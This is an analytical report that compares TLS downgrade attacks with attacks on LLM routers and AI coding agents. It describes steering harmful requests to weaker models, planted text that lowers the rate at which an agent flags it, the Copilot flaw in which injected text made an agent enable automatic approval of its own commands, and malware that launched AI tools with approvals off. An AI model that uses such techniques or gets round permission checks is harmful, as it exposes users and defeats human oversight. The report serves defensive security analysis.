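|---|---|---|
| With certificates that browsers trust | 36.7% | 6.5% |
| All HTTPS servers | 26.3% | 11.8% |
| At the million most popular domains | 9.6% | 8.5% |

The share in the first row fell sharply in a single week, apparently because a few companies could fix a large part of the web. According to Green's post, most of the exposed sites appeared to be on content delivery networks, companies such as Akamai that serve web pages for many customers, and these networks were removing the export suites. The most popular domains improved much less. By March 2016, the share in the first row was down to 1.8%.

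Browsers needed fixing too. In the days after the announcement, Adrian and his colleagues tested visitors to their website and found that 18% of 1.2 million page loads came from vulnerable software. About 7% of the vulnerable visitors appeared to use Firefox, which did not have the bug. The likely cause was other software that intercepted their connections and negotiated them on the browser's behalf. Adrian confirmed this behaviour in one anti-virus product.

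### Logjam and the incomplete signature

Browser makers could fix FREAK by correcting a bug, but Logjam, published in May 2015, exploited a flaw in TLS itself. The attack targeted Diffie-Hellman, a method that lets two parties agree on a secret over a public channel. The browser and server first agree on a large prime p and a number g. The browser picks a secret number a and sends gᵃ mod p, and the server picks a secret number b and sends gᵇ mod p. Both can then compute the shared secret, gᵃᵇ mod p. An eavesdropper would have to recover a or b from the numbers sent, which is very hard if p is large, but the export version limited p to 512 bits.

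The server signs p, g and its own number with its long-term key, but in TLS 1.2 and earlier the signature does not cover the name of the cipher suite. An attacker could therefore ask the server for the export version and pass its signed answer to the browser as though it belonged to the ordinary version. The signature was genuine, and browsers generally accepted whatever prime the server chose, including the short one.

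TLS's final check should have exposed the altered messages, but the strength of its keys depended on the negotiation it was meant to verify. Because those keys were derived from the weak exchange, an attacker who broke the exchange in time could also forge the check.

*Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019, updated from their 2015 paper) showed that this was practical. Most of the work of breaking a connection depends only on the prime it uses, and about 92% of the popular sites that supported the export version used one of two primes. After a week of preparation for each prime, the researchers could break a single connection in about 70 seconds, and they found ways to keep some browsers waiting that long.

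"Imperfect Forward Secrecy" reports that 8.4% of the HTTPS sites among the million most popular domains supported export Diffie-Hellman. For servers with browser-trusted certificates, the paper gives 3.4% in one place and 4.9% in another. Modern browsers never chose this mode on their own, so a count of connections without an attacker would have shown almost no use of it. Browser makers responded by rejecting short primes, which protected their users even on servers that had not changed.

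### DROWN and connections that never used the weak protocol

In 1996, Wagner and Bruce Schneier wrote that their attacks on SSL 2.0 would stop mattering once servers stopped accepting it. In *DROWN* (2016), Aviram, Schinzel and colleagues found that 17% of HTTPS servers still accepted SSL 2.0, although most modern browsers could not use it.

Their attack starts with recorded TLS connections that used ordinary RSA. The attacker takes an encrypted secret from one of them and sends altered versions of it to a server that accepts SSL 2.0 and has the same RSA key. Each response reveals a little about the decrypted contents, and after enough attempts the attacker can work out the original secret. To decrypt one out of about 1,000 recorded connections, the attacker needed some 40,000 connections to the server and about 2⁵⁰ trial computations. This took less than eight hours on rented computers and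 cost $440.

The SSL 2.0 server could be a mail server, because many organisations used the same key for their website and their email. About mail servers specifically, 28% of those on the main port for mail transfer accepted SSL 2.0. Key sharing raised the share of exposed HTTPS servers to 33%, almost twice the share that accepted SSL 2.0 themselves. Aviram and colleagues describe a common view that leaving SSL 2.0 on was fine, especially for email, since weak encryption seemed better than none. Some operators had tried to turn the old ciphers off, but a bug in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, let an attacker select them anyway.

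In this general form of DROWN, the victim's browser and the server negotiate a modern version of TLS. Nobody forces them into a weaker mode, so it isn't strictly a downgrade attack. The attack works through the RSA key that the old protocol shares with TLS, much as the attack on A5/2 worked through the shared GSM session key. A faster variant, which relied on other OpenSSL bugs, took less than a minute on one processor core. That was fast enough to interfere with a live connection and downgrade it from a better key-exchange method to RSA. The faster variant affected 26% of HTTPS servers.

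OpenSSL's developers changed the library so that nobody could configure a server in a vulnerable way. Even so, the share of exposed HTTPS servers fell only from 33% to 28% in the 25 days after the announcement, according to Adrian. The decline was much slower than with FREAK, perhaps because an operator had to find every machine that used the same key, including ones unrelated to the website.

### Sorting the attacks

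Bhargavan's conference talk *no more downgrades* listed five downgrade attacks on TLS from a period of just over a year. Alashwali and Rasmussen later compared fifteen, some of them theoretical. They classified each by what the attacker downgrades (an algorithm, the protocol version or the whole layer of encryption), where the vulnerability lies, how the attacker interferes with messages, and how bad the result is. The table classifies the attacks above by the first three criteria.

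| Attack | Weak mode | Reported exposure | What the attacker downgrades | Where the vulnerability lies | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POODLE, 2014 | SSL 3.0 | "Widespread", no figure | Version | Implementation | Dropping messages |
| FREAK, 2015 | 512-bit export RSA | 36.7% of browser-trusted servers | Algorithm | Implementation | Changing messages |
| Logjam, 2015 | 512-bit export Diffie-Hellman | 8.4% of popular HTTPS sites | Algorithm | Design | Changing messages |
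| DROWN, 2016 (faster variant) | RSA key exchange, with the key exposed through SSL 2.0 | 26% of HTTPS servers | Algorithm | Trust model | Changing messages |

The percentages refer to different groups of servers, so they can't be used to rank the attacks. It is more useful to know where each vulnerability lies, because that determines who can fix it. A software maker can patch a flaw in an implementation, but a design flaw requires a change to the protocol. The trust model covers arrangements outside the implementation and the protocol design, such as two servers sharing a key.

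Email is the main example of an attacker removing the whole encryption layer. Alashwali and Rasmussen cite a study that found evidence, at more than 41,000 mail servers, of corrupted requests to switch from plain text to TLS, which left messages unencrypted.

Their classification assumes a man in the middle, so it has no category for text planted in a document that an AI agent reads.

### What downgrade security means

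To say precisely when a protocol resists these attacks, Bhargavan and colleagues start with each party's configuration, which contains the modes it supports and its preferences among them. They write Nego for the function that gives the mode two configurations should produce when nobody interferes. A protocol is downgrade secure if, for every pair of configurations it promises to protect, a completed connection has

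mode = Nego(browser's configuration, server's configuration)

even with an attacker on the network, except with negligible probability.

Suppose a browser and a server both support a strong mode and a weak one but prefer the strong one. Nego gives the strong mode, so if they end up with the weak one, someone has downgraded them. If the server supports only the weak mode, Nego gives that mode, and using it is not a downgrade.

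Downgrade security depends heavily on which pairs of configurations a protocol is meant to protect. For SSH, which administrators use to log in to remote computers, Bhargavan and colleagues prove that a party's own settings alone can protect it if it requires strong signatures and honest keys. Both sides sign all the messages that determine the mode. TLS 1.2 lacks this guarantee. A browser that accepts only strong suites can still lose its protection if the server supports a weak Diffie-Hellman group and the browser accepts that group's prime.

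They also require that parties can never negotiate a mode that one of them has disabled. FREAK violated this rule because browsers that did not offer export RSA still accepted an export key.

With these definitions, they prove that if a protocol is downgrade secure, weak modes that the parties would never negotiate on their own do not make authentication less secure. The attacker's chance of success is at most the sum of three chances:

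- that a connection completes with no genuine partner at the other end
- that the attacker downgrades it
- that the attacker breaks authentication in a mode that should provide it

The old belief that an unused mode is harmless is correct under certain conditions, but TLS 1.2 and earlier versions did not generally meet them.

The theorem can't protect two parties that both enable a completely insecure mode, because no cryptographic method can stop an attacker from pushing them into it. It also assumes that the good modes remain secure while weak ones run beside them. A shared RSA key can break that assumption, as the DROWN attack showed two months after the paper came out.

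### Signalling, signing and retiring

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains TLS, publishes its standards in numbered documents called RFCs. Its first remedy, RFC 7507 (April 2015), dealt with the browsers' fallback. When a browser retries with an older version, it adds a special value to its list of suites to mark the attempt as a retry. A server that supports a newer version refuses the connection, because the first attempt should have worked. An old server ignores the value and continues with the connection.

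This solution distinguishes legitimate fallbacks from forced ones without cutting off old servers. But both the client and the server have to support it, and it relies on the older protocol version's check to stop an attacker from deleting the value. Bhargavan and colleagues point out that an attacker who can defeat that check, as in Logjam, can also get around the signal.

TLS 1.3, published as RFC 8446 in August 2018, extended the server's signature to cover everything in the handshake before it, including the browser's list and the server's choice. An attacker who changes either would have to forge a signature made with the server's long-term key, and breaking one connection's temporary keys no longer helps.

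Bhargavan and colleagues found three downgrade attacks on an earlier draft that already had this signature. Two relied on browsers and servers continuing to support old versions. An attacker could alter the version number or make the first connection attempts fail, and the parties would use TLS 1.2 with all its weaknesses. The third exploited the server's ability to ask the browser to try a different Diffie-Hellman group. The record of the handshake restarted at that point, so an attacker could insert the request unnoticed.

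The working group fixed the third by continuing the record across retries. For the other two, the researchers and the working group used the random number that every server sends in its first message, which older versions already sign. In the final standard, a TLS 1.3 server that negotiates an older version replaces the last eight bytes of this number with a fixed marker. A browser that supports TLS 1.3 recognises the marker and ends the connection, while an old browser treats it as part of the random number. The marker is less reliable if the older connection uses RSA key exchange, because the server then signs nothing during the handshake.

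TLS 1.3 also removed RSA key exchange and allowed only a few large Diffie-Hellman groups. However, Aviram and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a server could still expose connections under the proposed TLS 1.3 if it used the same certificate for an older version that supported RSA key exchange.

The last remedy was to retire the old versions. Standards prohibited SSL 2.0 in 2011 and SSL 3.0 in 2015. In March 2021, RFC 8996 prohibited TLS 1.0 and 1.1 and retired the fallback signal of RFC 7507. The marker was still needed because TLS 1.2 remained in use.

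As with A5/2, banning SSL 2.0 did not remove it from systems already in use. In 2016, five years after the ban, 17% of HTTPS servers still accepted it. Formally retiring a mode mainly gives software makers and auditors a reason to act, and removing it from a widely used library is probably more effective than asking each operator to disable it.

### A small example with invented numbers

Imagine a service with three modes. All the figures in this example are invented.

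| Mode | Share of connections | Chance that an attacker can read a connection in this mode |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 97% | 0.1% |
| Older | 3% | 2% |
| Obsolete | 0% | 60% |

An attacker who cannot change the mode has to take connections as they come. The average risk weights each mode by how often users choose it:

(0.97 × 0.1%) + (0.03 × 2%) + (0 × 60%) = 0.157%

The obsolete mode contributes nothing to this figure. Its risk could be 60% or 100%, and the average would be the same.

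If an attacker can force any of the three modes, the risk is that of the worst one, 60%, or about 380 times the average, even though no user ever chose that mode.

Removing the obsolete mode leaves the average risk at 0.157%, but it cuts the risk when an attacker can force a mode from 60% to 2%. If the service instead persuades its last 3% of users to upgrade but keeps all three modes, the average falls to 0.1% and the risk when an attacker can force a mode stays at 60%. A team that tracks only the average would wrongly choose to persuade users rather than remove the mode. Making the negotiation downgrade secure stops the attacker from forcing a mode and returns the risk to 0.157%, provided the modes share no secret.

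The worst case can overstate the risk, since most attackers are not in a position to interfere with a given connection. If only one attacker in a hundred can force a downgrade, the overall risk is (0.99 × 0.157%) + (0.01 × 60%), or about 0.76%, which is far below the worst case of 60% but nearly five times the average of 0.157%.

If no honest user uses a mode, that is also a good reason to remove it. Export Diffie-Hellman, which Logjam exploited, is close to this case, since browsers never chose it and their users lost nothing when it disappeared. The older mode in the example would be harder to retire because 3% of connections depend on it.

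### Five conditions for a working downgrade

The cases from GSM to TLS suggest that a downgrade attack works only if five conditions hold. None is specific to encryption, so an AI service can also be checked for them. Attacks like the general form of DROWN are different because they do not change which mode is chosen and need only a weak mode that shares a secret with a strong one.

1. The system retains the weak mode. Sometimes support at one end is enough, as with the servers in Logjam.
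2. An outsider can influence the choice of mode. The attacker may be able to edit the negotiation, but causing a failure also works if the system responds by falling back.
3. The parties do not authenticate the choice, or they authenticate it with something the attacker can break. TLS 1.2 had a check on the whole handshake, but its strength depended on the keys that the attacker had weakened.
4. The victim does not notice or object. A browser that rejects short primes objects on its user's behalf, which is more dependable than a warning the user has to understand.
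5. The weak mode is worse in a way the attacker can use. In the retry attack on the draft of TLS 1.3, an attacker could push both sides to a Diffie-Hellman group they liked less, but the draft allowed no group that anyone knew how to break. Alashwali and Rasmussen therefore class the damage as weakened rather than broken security. The attacker would have changed the mode and still been unable to read anything.

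## Routers and older models, 2023 to 2026

By design, a router meets two of the five conditions for a downgrade attack. It uses a cheaper model alongside a better one, so the service retains a weaker mode. It also chooses between the models by reading the request, so anyone who writes part of the request may influence the choice. Whether the cheaper model is easier to misuse or hijack depends on the two models. Most research on routers has instead studied whether an attacker can get the expensive model for the price of the cheap one.

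### How routers and cascades choose a model

Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025), in *Rerouting LLM Routers*, describe the usual design for two models. The router computes a score S(x) for each request x, which estimates how much the request needs the better model, and compares it with a threshold τ:

- if S(x) < τ, the cheap model answers
- if S(x) ≥ τ, the strong model answers

Computing the score has to take little processing, or it would use up the savings. Much of the research uses four routers from the open-source project RouteLLM, each of which computes the score differently. The first finds similar past questions and checks which model's answers people preferred. The second, called matrix factorisation, represents the question and each model as lists of numbers and calculates how well they match. The third uses BERT, a small language model that classifies text. The fourth uses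 a larger language model, trained to grade requests on a scale from 1 to 5. All four predict the quality of the answer, and none scores how dangerous the request is.

The operator chooses the threshold τ by scoring a sample of typical requests. To send half of them to the strong model, for example, it sets τ to the median score. The setting only suits traffic that resembles the sample. When Shafran and colleagues set the threshold on general chat and then tried multiple-choice and maths questions, the routers sent about 98% of those questions to the strong model.

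A cascade sends each request to the cheapest model first, checks the answer, and moves on to a more expensive model only if the answer isn't good enough. FrugalGPT, a 2023 design, works this way. A router, by contrast, assesses the question before any model has answered it. A cascade that checks only quality has no basis for rejecting a fluent, complete answer to a dangerous question, so if the cheapest model answers, the request may never reach the better-protected model.

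### GPT-5's router and the return of GPT-4o

Routing reached hundreds of millions of people in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT. *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) reported that many users had assumed GPT-5 was a single model and disliked having a router choose among several variants for them. Others missed the older models. OpenAI quickly brought back GPT-4o for some paying users and said it had fixed a fault in the routing. It also let people choose among three settings, which The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes* describes as a shift away from automatic routing.

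The variants OpenAI listed for this router were all GPT-5 models, so a weaker answer could come from a smaller or faster model rather than an older one. But routing also gives providers a reason to keep old models. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, told Goldman that many facts stay accurate for years, so a provider can send some questions to an older model and get more use out of the money it spent on training. GSM operators kept A5/2 because replacing it was a nuisance, but a provider may keep an old model because it is still useful.

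In December 2025, OpenAI stopped using the router for people on the free plan and the cheap Go plan. They now got GPT-5.2 Instant, the fastest and cheapest model in its series, unless they selected a reasoning model by hand. Plus and Pro subscribers kept the router. Storyboard18's *ChatGPT free users shifted to GPT-5.2 Instant* (2025) dates the change to release notes of December 11. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, which cites WIRED, the slow reasoning models had reduced daily use and were expensive. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that the router raised the share of free users who used a reasoning model from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24%.

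GPT-5's router mostly moved people to a stronger model than they would have chosen. Removing it gave free users a weaker default, but that was a product decision, not an attack. The router also sent conversations with signs of psychological distress to models designed to handle them. OpenAI justified dropping this for free users by saying that GPT-5.2 Instant scored better on safety benchmarks. That may be a fair trade, since a default model that handles such conversations well doesn't depend on a router to recognise them.

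### Control-plane integrity

Shafran and colleagues borrow a term from networking and call the part of a system that decides which models handle a request its control plane. Control-plane integrity means that nobody can subvert those decisions by writing a request in a particular way. The definition depends on a policy that the operator chooses. In their main example, the policy limits costs:

(requests sent to the strong model) ÷ (all requests) ≤ ε

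An attacker who makes the system exceed ε has broken its integrity. The same definition would apply if an operator adopted a safety policy, such as requiring that every harmful request go to the better-protected model.

TLS 1.3 protects its negotiation with a signature, but a router has no separate negotiation to sign, because it chooses a model based on the same text that the model will answer. Signing the request would only prove who sent it, which doesn't help when the sender wrote the text that steers the router or unknowingly pasted it in as part of a document.

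The right choice is also harder to identify for a router than in TLS. In TLS, the two sides' settings determine it, but a router only estimates which model a request needs, and its estimate may be wrong without any attack. The closest equivalent is the router's choice for the same question without the added text, which the experiments use as their baseline.

### Pushing requests towards the expensive model

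In their main experiments, Shafran and colleagues pushed requests towards the stronger model. The attacker could be a customer who wants the best model at the cheap rate, or someone who wants to run up another company's bill. Asking the router for the strong model usually failed and sometimes had the opposite effect, since a router scores a request and doesn't necessarily follow instructions in it. Short pieces of text found by automated search worked much better. When the researchers had full knowledge of the router, these texts redirected between 73% and 100% of the requests that would otherwise have gone to the weak model.

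Attackers who knew only a different router from the one they were attacking succeeded less often. For multiple-choice questions, their success rate ranged from 16% to 82%, depending on the pair of routers. Results also varied across commercial services. On Unify, the added text moved 79% to 91% of the weak model's requests to the strong model and increased the total cost by a factor of 1.7. On NotDiamond, it moved only 15% to 21%, though this service already sent 82% of ordinary requests to the strong model. On OpenRouter, some of the texts had no effect, while others moved every request from a cheap model to GPT-4o, which raised the cost more than eightfold.

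Tang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Route to Rome Attack*, also pushed requests towards stronger, more expensive models. Their attacker sees only which model the router picked and can send up to 120 trial requests. Across six sets of questions, the average share going to strong models rose from 40% to 89% on the BERT-based router, but only from 67% to 74% on another, P2L. They also tried GPT-5, but outsiders can't see which model its router picks, so they had to reuse text they had developed against OpenRouter.

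Most commercial routing services show which model answered so customers can check their bills. This helps customers notice a downgrade, but it also lets an attacker see which attempts worked. The disclosure is probably still worth it, since Shafran and colleagues' attacks worked without any feedback from the target router.

These upward pushes show that text in a request can influence routing. They are not evidence that safety falls, because the request goes to the stronger model, which was also the safer one in the pairs tested for safety so far. The operator loses money, and the user may get a better answer.

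In an appendix, Shafran and colleagues tested the opposite attack, which sends requests to the weaker model. They moved 9% to 80% of requests down on three of the RouteLLM routers, but only 1% to 5% on the fourth, which uses a language model to grade requests. On that router, the added text in most cases moved many more requests up than down. They did not measure whether the answers became less safe.

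### Pushing requests towards the weaker model

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RerouteGuard*, a paper from January 2026, did measure this. They divide attacks on routers into three classes:

- In cost escalation, an attacker pushes simple requests to the expensive model.
- In quality hijacking, an attacker pushes difficult requests to the weak model, so that the user gets a worse answer.
- In safety bypass, an attacker pushes a harmful request to a model that is more likely to comply.

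In the first two classes, a man in the middle intercepts a legitimate user's request and adds text to it, while in safety bypass the attacker is the user. None of the three quite matches the GSM pattern, in which an outsider removes a legitimate user's protection. Quality hijacking is the closest. On the most affected router, it lowered the score on a set of school maths problems from 38 to 15 out of 100.

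But a man in the middle who can edit a request can already read it and replace the question, so steering the router adds little. In GSM, by contrast, the attacker needed the downgrade to get at the contents of an encrypted call.

For the safety test, Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o as the strong model and Mixtral 8x7B, a free model from Mistral, as the weak one. They asked 50 harmful questions, each directly and in four jailbreak versions, for a total of 250 requests. They set the thresholds so that about half the requests would go to each model without an attack, and had another model judge whether the answers were harmful. The ranges below cover the attack methods they tried on each router.

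| Router | Harmful answers without steering | Harmful answers with steering | Share sent to Mixtral with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar past questions | 45.2% | 46.7% to 58.9% | 53.3% to 72.6% |
| Matrix factorisation | 42.8% | 63.7% to 73.4% | 81.3% to 96.2% |
| BERT classifier | 45.2% | 47.3% to 52.4% | 54.0% to 61.4% |
| Language model that grades requests | 40.4% | 39.0% to 50.8% | 46.6% to 67.0% |

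Steering had a large effect on one router and a modest or inconsistent effect on the other three. On the last of these, two of the three methods slightly reduced harmful answers because they sent more requests to GPT-4o.

The individual models explain most of these results. On the same 250 requests, GPT-4o gave harmful answers 10.4% of the time and Mixtral 76%. If a share w of the requests goes to Mixtral, one would expect a harmful-answer rate of about

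76% × w + 10.4% × (1 − w)

With an even split, this comes to 43.2%, close to what the four routers produced before any steering. With 96.2% of requests going to Mixtral, it comes to 73.5%, and the measured figure was 73.4%. The added text seems to have raised the figure simply by changing which model answered.

So an operator that switched from GPT-4o alone to an even split would have raised the rate of harmful answers from 10.4% to more than 40% without any attack on the router. Steering then added at most 13.7 percentage points on three of the four routers. The formula also implies that steering would have made no difference if the cheap model had refused as reliably as the expensive one. Checking the cheap model's refusals before deployment is therefore at least as useful to an operator as hardening the router.

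The exact numbers warrant caution because both models were old by 2026, and a gap of 66 percentage points between them is unusually good for an attacker. The highest figure, 73.4%, also required access to the router's scores. Zhang and colleagues' method for attackers with no access at all reached 63.7% on the same router, but they used the four target routers to help prepare it, so the test wasn't fully blind.

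SecurityWeek's *GPT-5 Has a Vulnerability* reported that the security company Adversa AI had inferred from GPT-5's inconsistent refusals that users could steer requests to less protected models. The article includes no reply from OpenAI.

### Detecting steered requests

Zhang and colleagues also built a filter, RerouteGuard, which checks requests before they reach the router. It compares each request with four ordinary ones and blocks it if most of the comparisons suggest that someone has added steering text. In their tests it caught nearly every steered request and took about nine milliseconds per check.

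The alternatives did much worse. One existing safety filter flagged almost every ordinary request, and another was about as accurate as random guessing, although neither was built for this task. A majority vote among the four routers didn't help either, because the same added text fooled most of them.

The headline result is weaker evidence for safety than it looks. To measure how many attacks still succeeded with the filter in place, the researchers used attacks that push requests towards the strong model, which cost money but don't lead to a less careful model. When attackers had full access to the filter and adapted to it, 26% to 32% of attempts got through. Zhang and colleagues report an average false alarm rate below 2.5% in one place and below 4% in another. At 2.5%, a service with a million ordinary requests a day would block 25,000 of them.

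An operator also has to decide what to do with a flagged request. Shafran and colleagues mention rejecting it or sending it to the weak model. Sending it to the weak model makes sense if cost is the only concern. But if that model is also less protected, the operator would be sending suspicious requests where an attacker might want them.

### Routing for safety

Some operators instead use routers to try to send each request to the model that will handle it most safely. In *False Floors*, Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) examine whether this is better than using one safe model for every request.

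Whether routing reduces harm depends on whether new requests resemble the ones used to train the router. When they did, routing led to less harm than even a single model chosen with hindsight, by 1.5 to 3.6 percentage points. But when Bhatti and Vaddina tested the router on whole categories of harmful requests left out of its training, it typically tied with the single model that had looked safest on the training data. Often this was because the router sent every test request to that model, which happened in 91% of cases when it had two models to choose from.

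Bhatti and Vaddina tested agents on AgentDojo, a collection of tasks containing planted text meant to hijack the agent. Even a perfect router would have reduced harm by no more than two percentage points, because it had to choose a model before the agent came across the planted text. This result may not generalise well. One of the models was already so resistant that there was little left to gain, and Bhatti and Vaddina acknowledge that they had no natural set of models with complementary weaknesses.

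Still, this makes routing for safety hard to justify when attackers are likely to try new attacks. A provider that cares mainly about safety could use one well-protected model and lose little safety, and attackers would have no routing decision to influence. But this approach has other drawbacks. In a pool of 44 models, the least harmful one refused harmless requests at 1.62 times the median rate, and a single strong model costs more to run than a mixture.

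Bhatti and Vaddina also consider an attacker who can force a share of requests onto the cheap branch of a cascade. They assume this is possible, citing Zhang and colleagues, and did not run such an attack. If the attacker can force every request, the system is exactly as harmful as its cheapest model. They don't trust their estimates for attackers who can force only some requests, because they calculated them as if requests were forced at random, and a real attacker would pick the useful ones. Some cascades were slightly less harmful than a single model for the same budget, but Bhatti and Vaddina recommend them only if either an attacker can't influence the routing or the model an attacker could force requests onto is itself safe.

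In a separate experiment, an attacker plants text in something an agent reads, worded to make the agent less likely to mention it. This wording lowered the rate at which GPT-5.4 flagged the planted text from 22.6% to 3.0%. Bhatti and Vaddina then used logged runs to estimate the effect on a system that hands a task to a fallback model whenever the first model raises no flag, so that fewer flags mean the fallback handles more tasks.

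The attack reduced estimated harm by 4.9 to 10.6 percentage points when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was among the possible fallbacks, because that model resisted nearly all the planted text. Without Sonnet 4.6, the same attack increased estimated harm by 2.3 to 8.9 points. An attacker who triggers a fallback may therefore reach a more resistant model, and the only way to know is to test the fallback against the same attack.

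### Are older models less protected?

The best public evidence that protection improves between generations comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In a December 2025 report, it compared two models released six months apart. Its experts needed 40 times as long to find a jailbreak for biological misuse in the newer one. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by one of the institute's researchers, gives the times as about ten minutes for the older model, using an attack that was already public, and more than seven hours for the newer one.

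That is a big improvement in half a year, and it suggests that keeping an old model available can undo a lot of safety work. But the comparison covers only two models and one kind of request. Davies also reported that safeguards against biological misuse took five hours to get past, while those against other harmful content took ten minutes, so developers seem to have focused on the most dangerous topics. For many other requests, an attacker may gain little from using an older model. The institute also found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, including the newest.

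OpenAI compared GPT-5's reasoning model with its predecessor, o3, and found that the newer model was safer, especially on requests that could have either a harmless or a harmful purpose, and that its remaining failures were less severe. OpenAI was assessing its own product, but its findings are consistent with the institute's tests.

A model's age is at best a rough guide to how well it refuses harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues ran their 250 harmful requests on a November 2023 version of GPT-4 and on the newer GPT-4o. The older model gave harmful answers to 14% and the newer one to 10.4%, a difference of nine answers. Mixtral, released about a month after that version of GPT-4, gave harmful answers to 76%. In this test, the developer mattered far more than the model's generation. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* likewise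 says that protection still varies across companies.

Capability is also a poor guide to how well a model resists jailbreaks. Davies found that scores on capability benchmarks explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance, and attributed improvements in resistance to engineering work on safeguards. If much of the protection comes from such work, providers can do some of it for old models too, for example by putting a current safety classifier in front of them. They may not do so, because old models bring in less money and attention than new ones.

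All of these tests measure jailbreaks. They provide much less evidence about whether an older model is easier to hijack with planted text, which matters more to a legitimate user whose request goes to the wrong model.

### Choosing an older model openly

Someone who wants a less careful model may not need to trick a router. Until early 2026, a ChatGPT subscriber could pick an older model from a menu. Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) notes that only paying subscribers had this menu and that some of the older models required the more expensive plans. These limits were not much of an obstacle to a determined person. After OpenAI removed GPT-4o from the menu, developers could still call it through the API. Anyone can also download and run open-weight models, which Davies found 15 times easier to compromise than closed systems.

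For misuse, this objection is mostly right. Steering a router takes some skill and may fail, while selecting or downloading an older model works every time. If a provider secures its router but offers the same weak model openly, with the same weak protection, it has blocked only the harder way to reach that model.

The objection is less convincing when the router leads to a model that the provider doesn't offer separately, or when a company builds its own chatbot on a routing service. A shop's customers, for example, can't choose which model its chatbot uses. If a customer steers it to a model that produces something harmful, the shop is responsible for the output, even if the customer could have got it elsewhere.

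The objection also doesn't apply to an attacker who wants to harm another user. Somebody who plants text in a document can't select an older model from the victim's menu, so influencing the router may be the only way to change which model reads the document. Shafran and colleagues list indirect attacks on routing, which work through innocent users, as future research. Zhang and colleagues tested harmful requests only with the user as the attacker. Bhatti and Vaddina studied planted text and influence on routing as separate threats and didn't combine them in any experiment.

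## Reduced safety modes in AI agents, 2025 and 2026

In 2025, researchers showed that planted text could make a coding agent stop asking its user for approval before acting. The agent still used the same model, and an attacker who plants text in a document may have no way to change which model reads it.

### From asking first to skipping the checks

Claude Code's permission modes range from manual, which asks before most actions, to the loosest, which skips nearly all checks. Between them are the reviewed mode and a mode slightly looser than manual that lets the agent edit files in the project folder freely. Rules that users or administrators write to forbid an action apply in every mode, including the loosest.

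The loosest mode is for unattended work, such as an overnight task or an automated test run. Anthropic advises using it only in isolated environments, such as a virtual machine, where a bad command can do little damage.

A sandbox isolates a program by limiting the files and network addresses it can reach. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring. Many people just skip the prompts. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 25% of interactive sessions start in the loosest mode. Interactive sessions normally have a person at the keyboard, so many of these were probably not the unattended jobs that justify the mode, although some may have run in isolation.

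This popularity makes the mode harder to retire than the export ciphers in web encryption, which browsers never chose on their own. If Anthropic removed the mode, some users would probably recreate it. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that pre-approved some commands, and many of those rules in practice allowed almost any command.

The standards that connect agents to other software do not always require approval either. *AgentRFC* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) examined a protocol that links code editors to agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and found that it makes asking for permission optional. Whether an agent asks for permission therefore depends on the product.

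### The Copilot flaw of August 2025

GitHub Copilot is a coding assistant that can work as an agent inside Microsoft's code editors. On August 12, 2025, Microsoft published an advisory on a flaw in Copilot, CVE-2025-53773, rated its severity 7.8 out of 10, and released a fix for Visual Studio 2022.

GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* explains the problem in Visual Studio Code, a separate editor. When the agent edited a file, the editor saved the change before asking the user to keep or undo it. Some of the editor's settings were in files that the agent could edit, and changes to them took effect immediately. Text planted in something the agent read could therefore get it to turn on automatic approval. The attacker could then have the agent run commands on the developer's computer without asking for approval.

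Microsoft's advisory, reproduced in GCVE's *MSRC_CVE-2025-53773* (2025), calls the flaw a command injection and does not mention approval settings. But Wiz's *CVE-2025-53773* links the same CVE number to Copilot's ability to change project files without approval. Microsoft's advisory also credits Johann Rehberger and Markus Vervier, the two outside researchers whose reports GitHub describes.

Cyber Security News' *GitHub Copilot RCE Vulnerability* says that the vulnerability was reported to Microsoft on June 29, 2025, and that Microsoft was already tracking it. The fix requires a user's explicit approval before an agent changes configuration files that affect security. Microsoft's advisory lists no known exploitation and rates future exploitation as less likely.

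The flaw met all five conditions for a working downgrade. The editor still had an automatic approval mode, and an outsider could influence the choice of mode through planted text. The editor applied the new setting without checking whether the user had chosen it. The fourth condition, that the victim does not notice or object, is the least clear-cut, since GitHub notes that the edit was visible on screen, but it took effect before the user could undo it. The looser mode was also worse in a way the attacker could use, because planted instructions could lead the agent to run commands without an approval prompt.

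This is probably the closest match to GSM among the public cases involving AI agents. A developer who had never wanted automatic approval was exposed because the editor supported it. An important difference is that the agent could edit the settings meant to restrain it, while a GSM attacker had to imitate a base station.

GitHub's researcher also found two ways an attacker could use planted text to send a user's access token to an outside website without the user's approval. Neither was a downgrade attack, because the editor stayed in the same mode, which did not require approval for those actions. GitHub and the editor's developers fixed this by requiring approval for unfamiliar addresses.

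A November fix followed the August one. STAR Labs' *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code* (2025) lists CVE-2025-62453, a flaw in which poor checking of AI output let an attacker get around a security feature. It scored 5 out of 10 for severity, and Microsoft again reported no exploitation.

### The Nx compromise

Two weeks after the Copilot advisory, criminals tried to use the least restrictive modes of several AI tools in a real attack. They went through Nx, a set of software-building packages installed about six million times a week. Strumpflohner writes in *S1ngularity*, the maintainers' report, that the attackers used a stolen publishing token to release malicious versions on August 26, 2025, and that these stayed available for four hours.

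The malware ran when someone installed a package. It collected passwords, tokens and other credentials, and published them under the victim's GitHub account. It also looked for the AI tools Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q, and started them with approvals turned off so that they would search for more files to steal.

Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* counts more than 1,700 users whose secrets leaked publicly, and GitGuardian (2025) found 2,349 distinct secrets in 1,079 repositories. The attackers then used stolen GitHub tokens to make victims' private repositories public. Wiz counted over 6,700 of these repositories, and GitGuardian counted 10,767.

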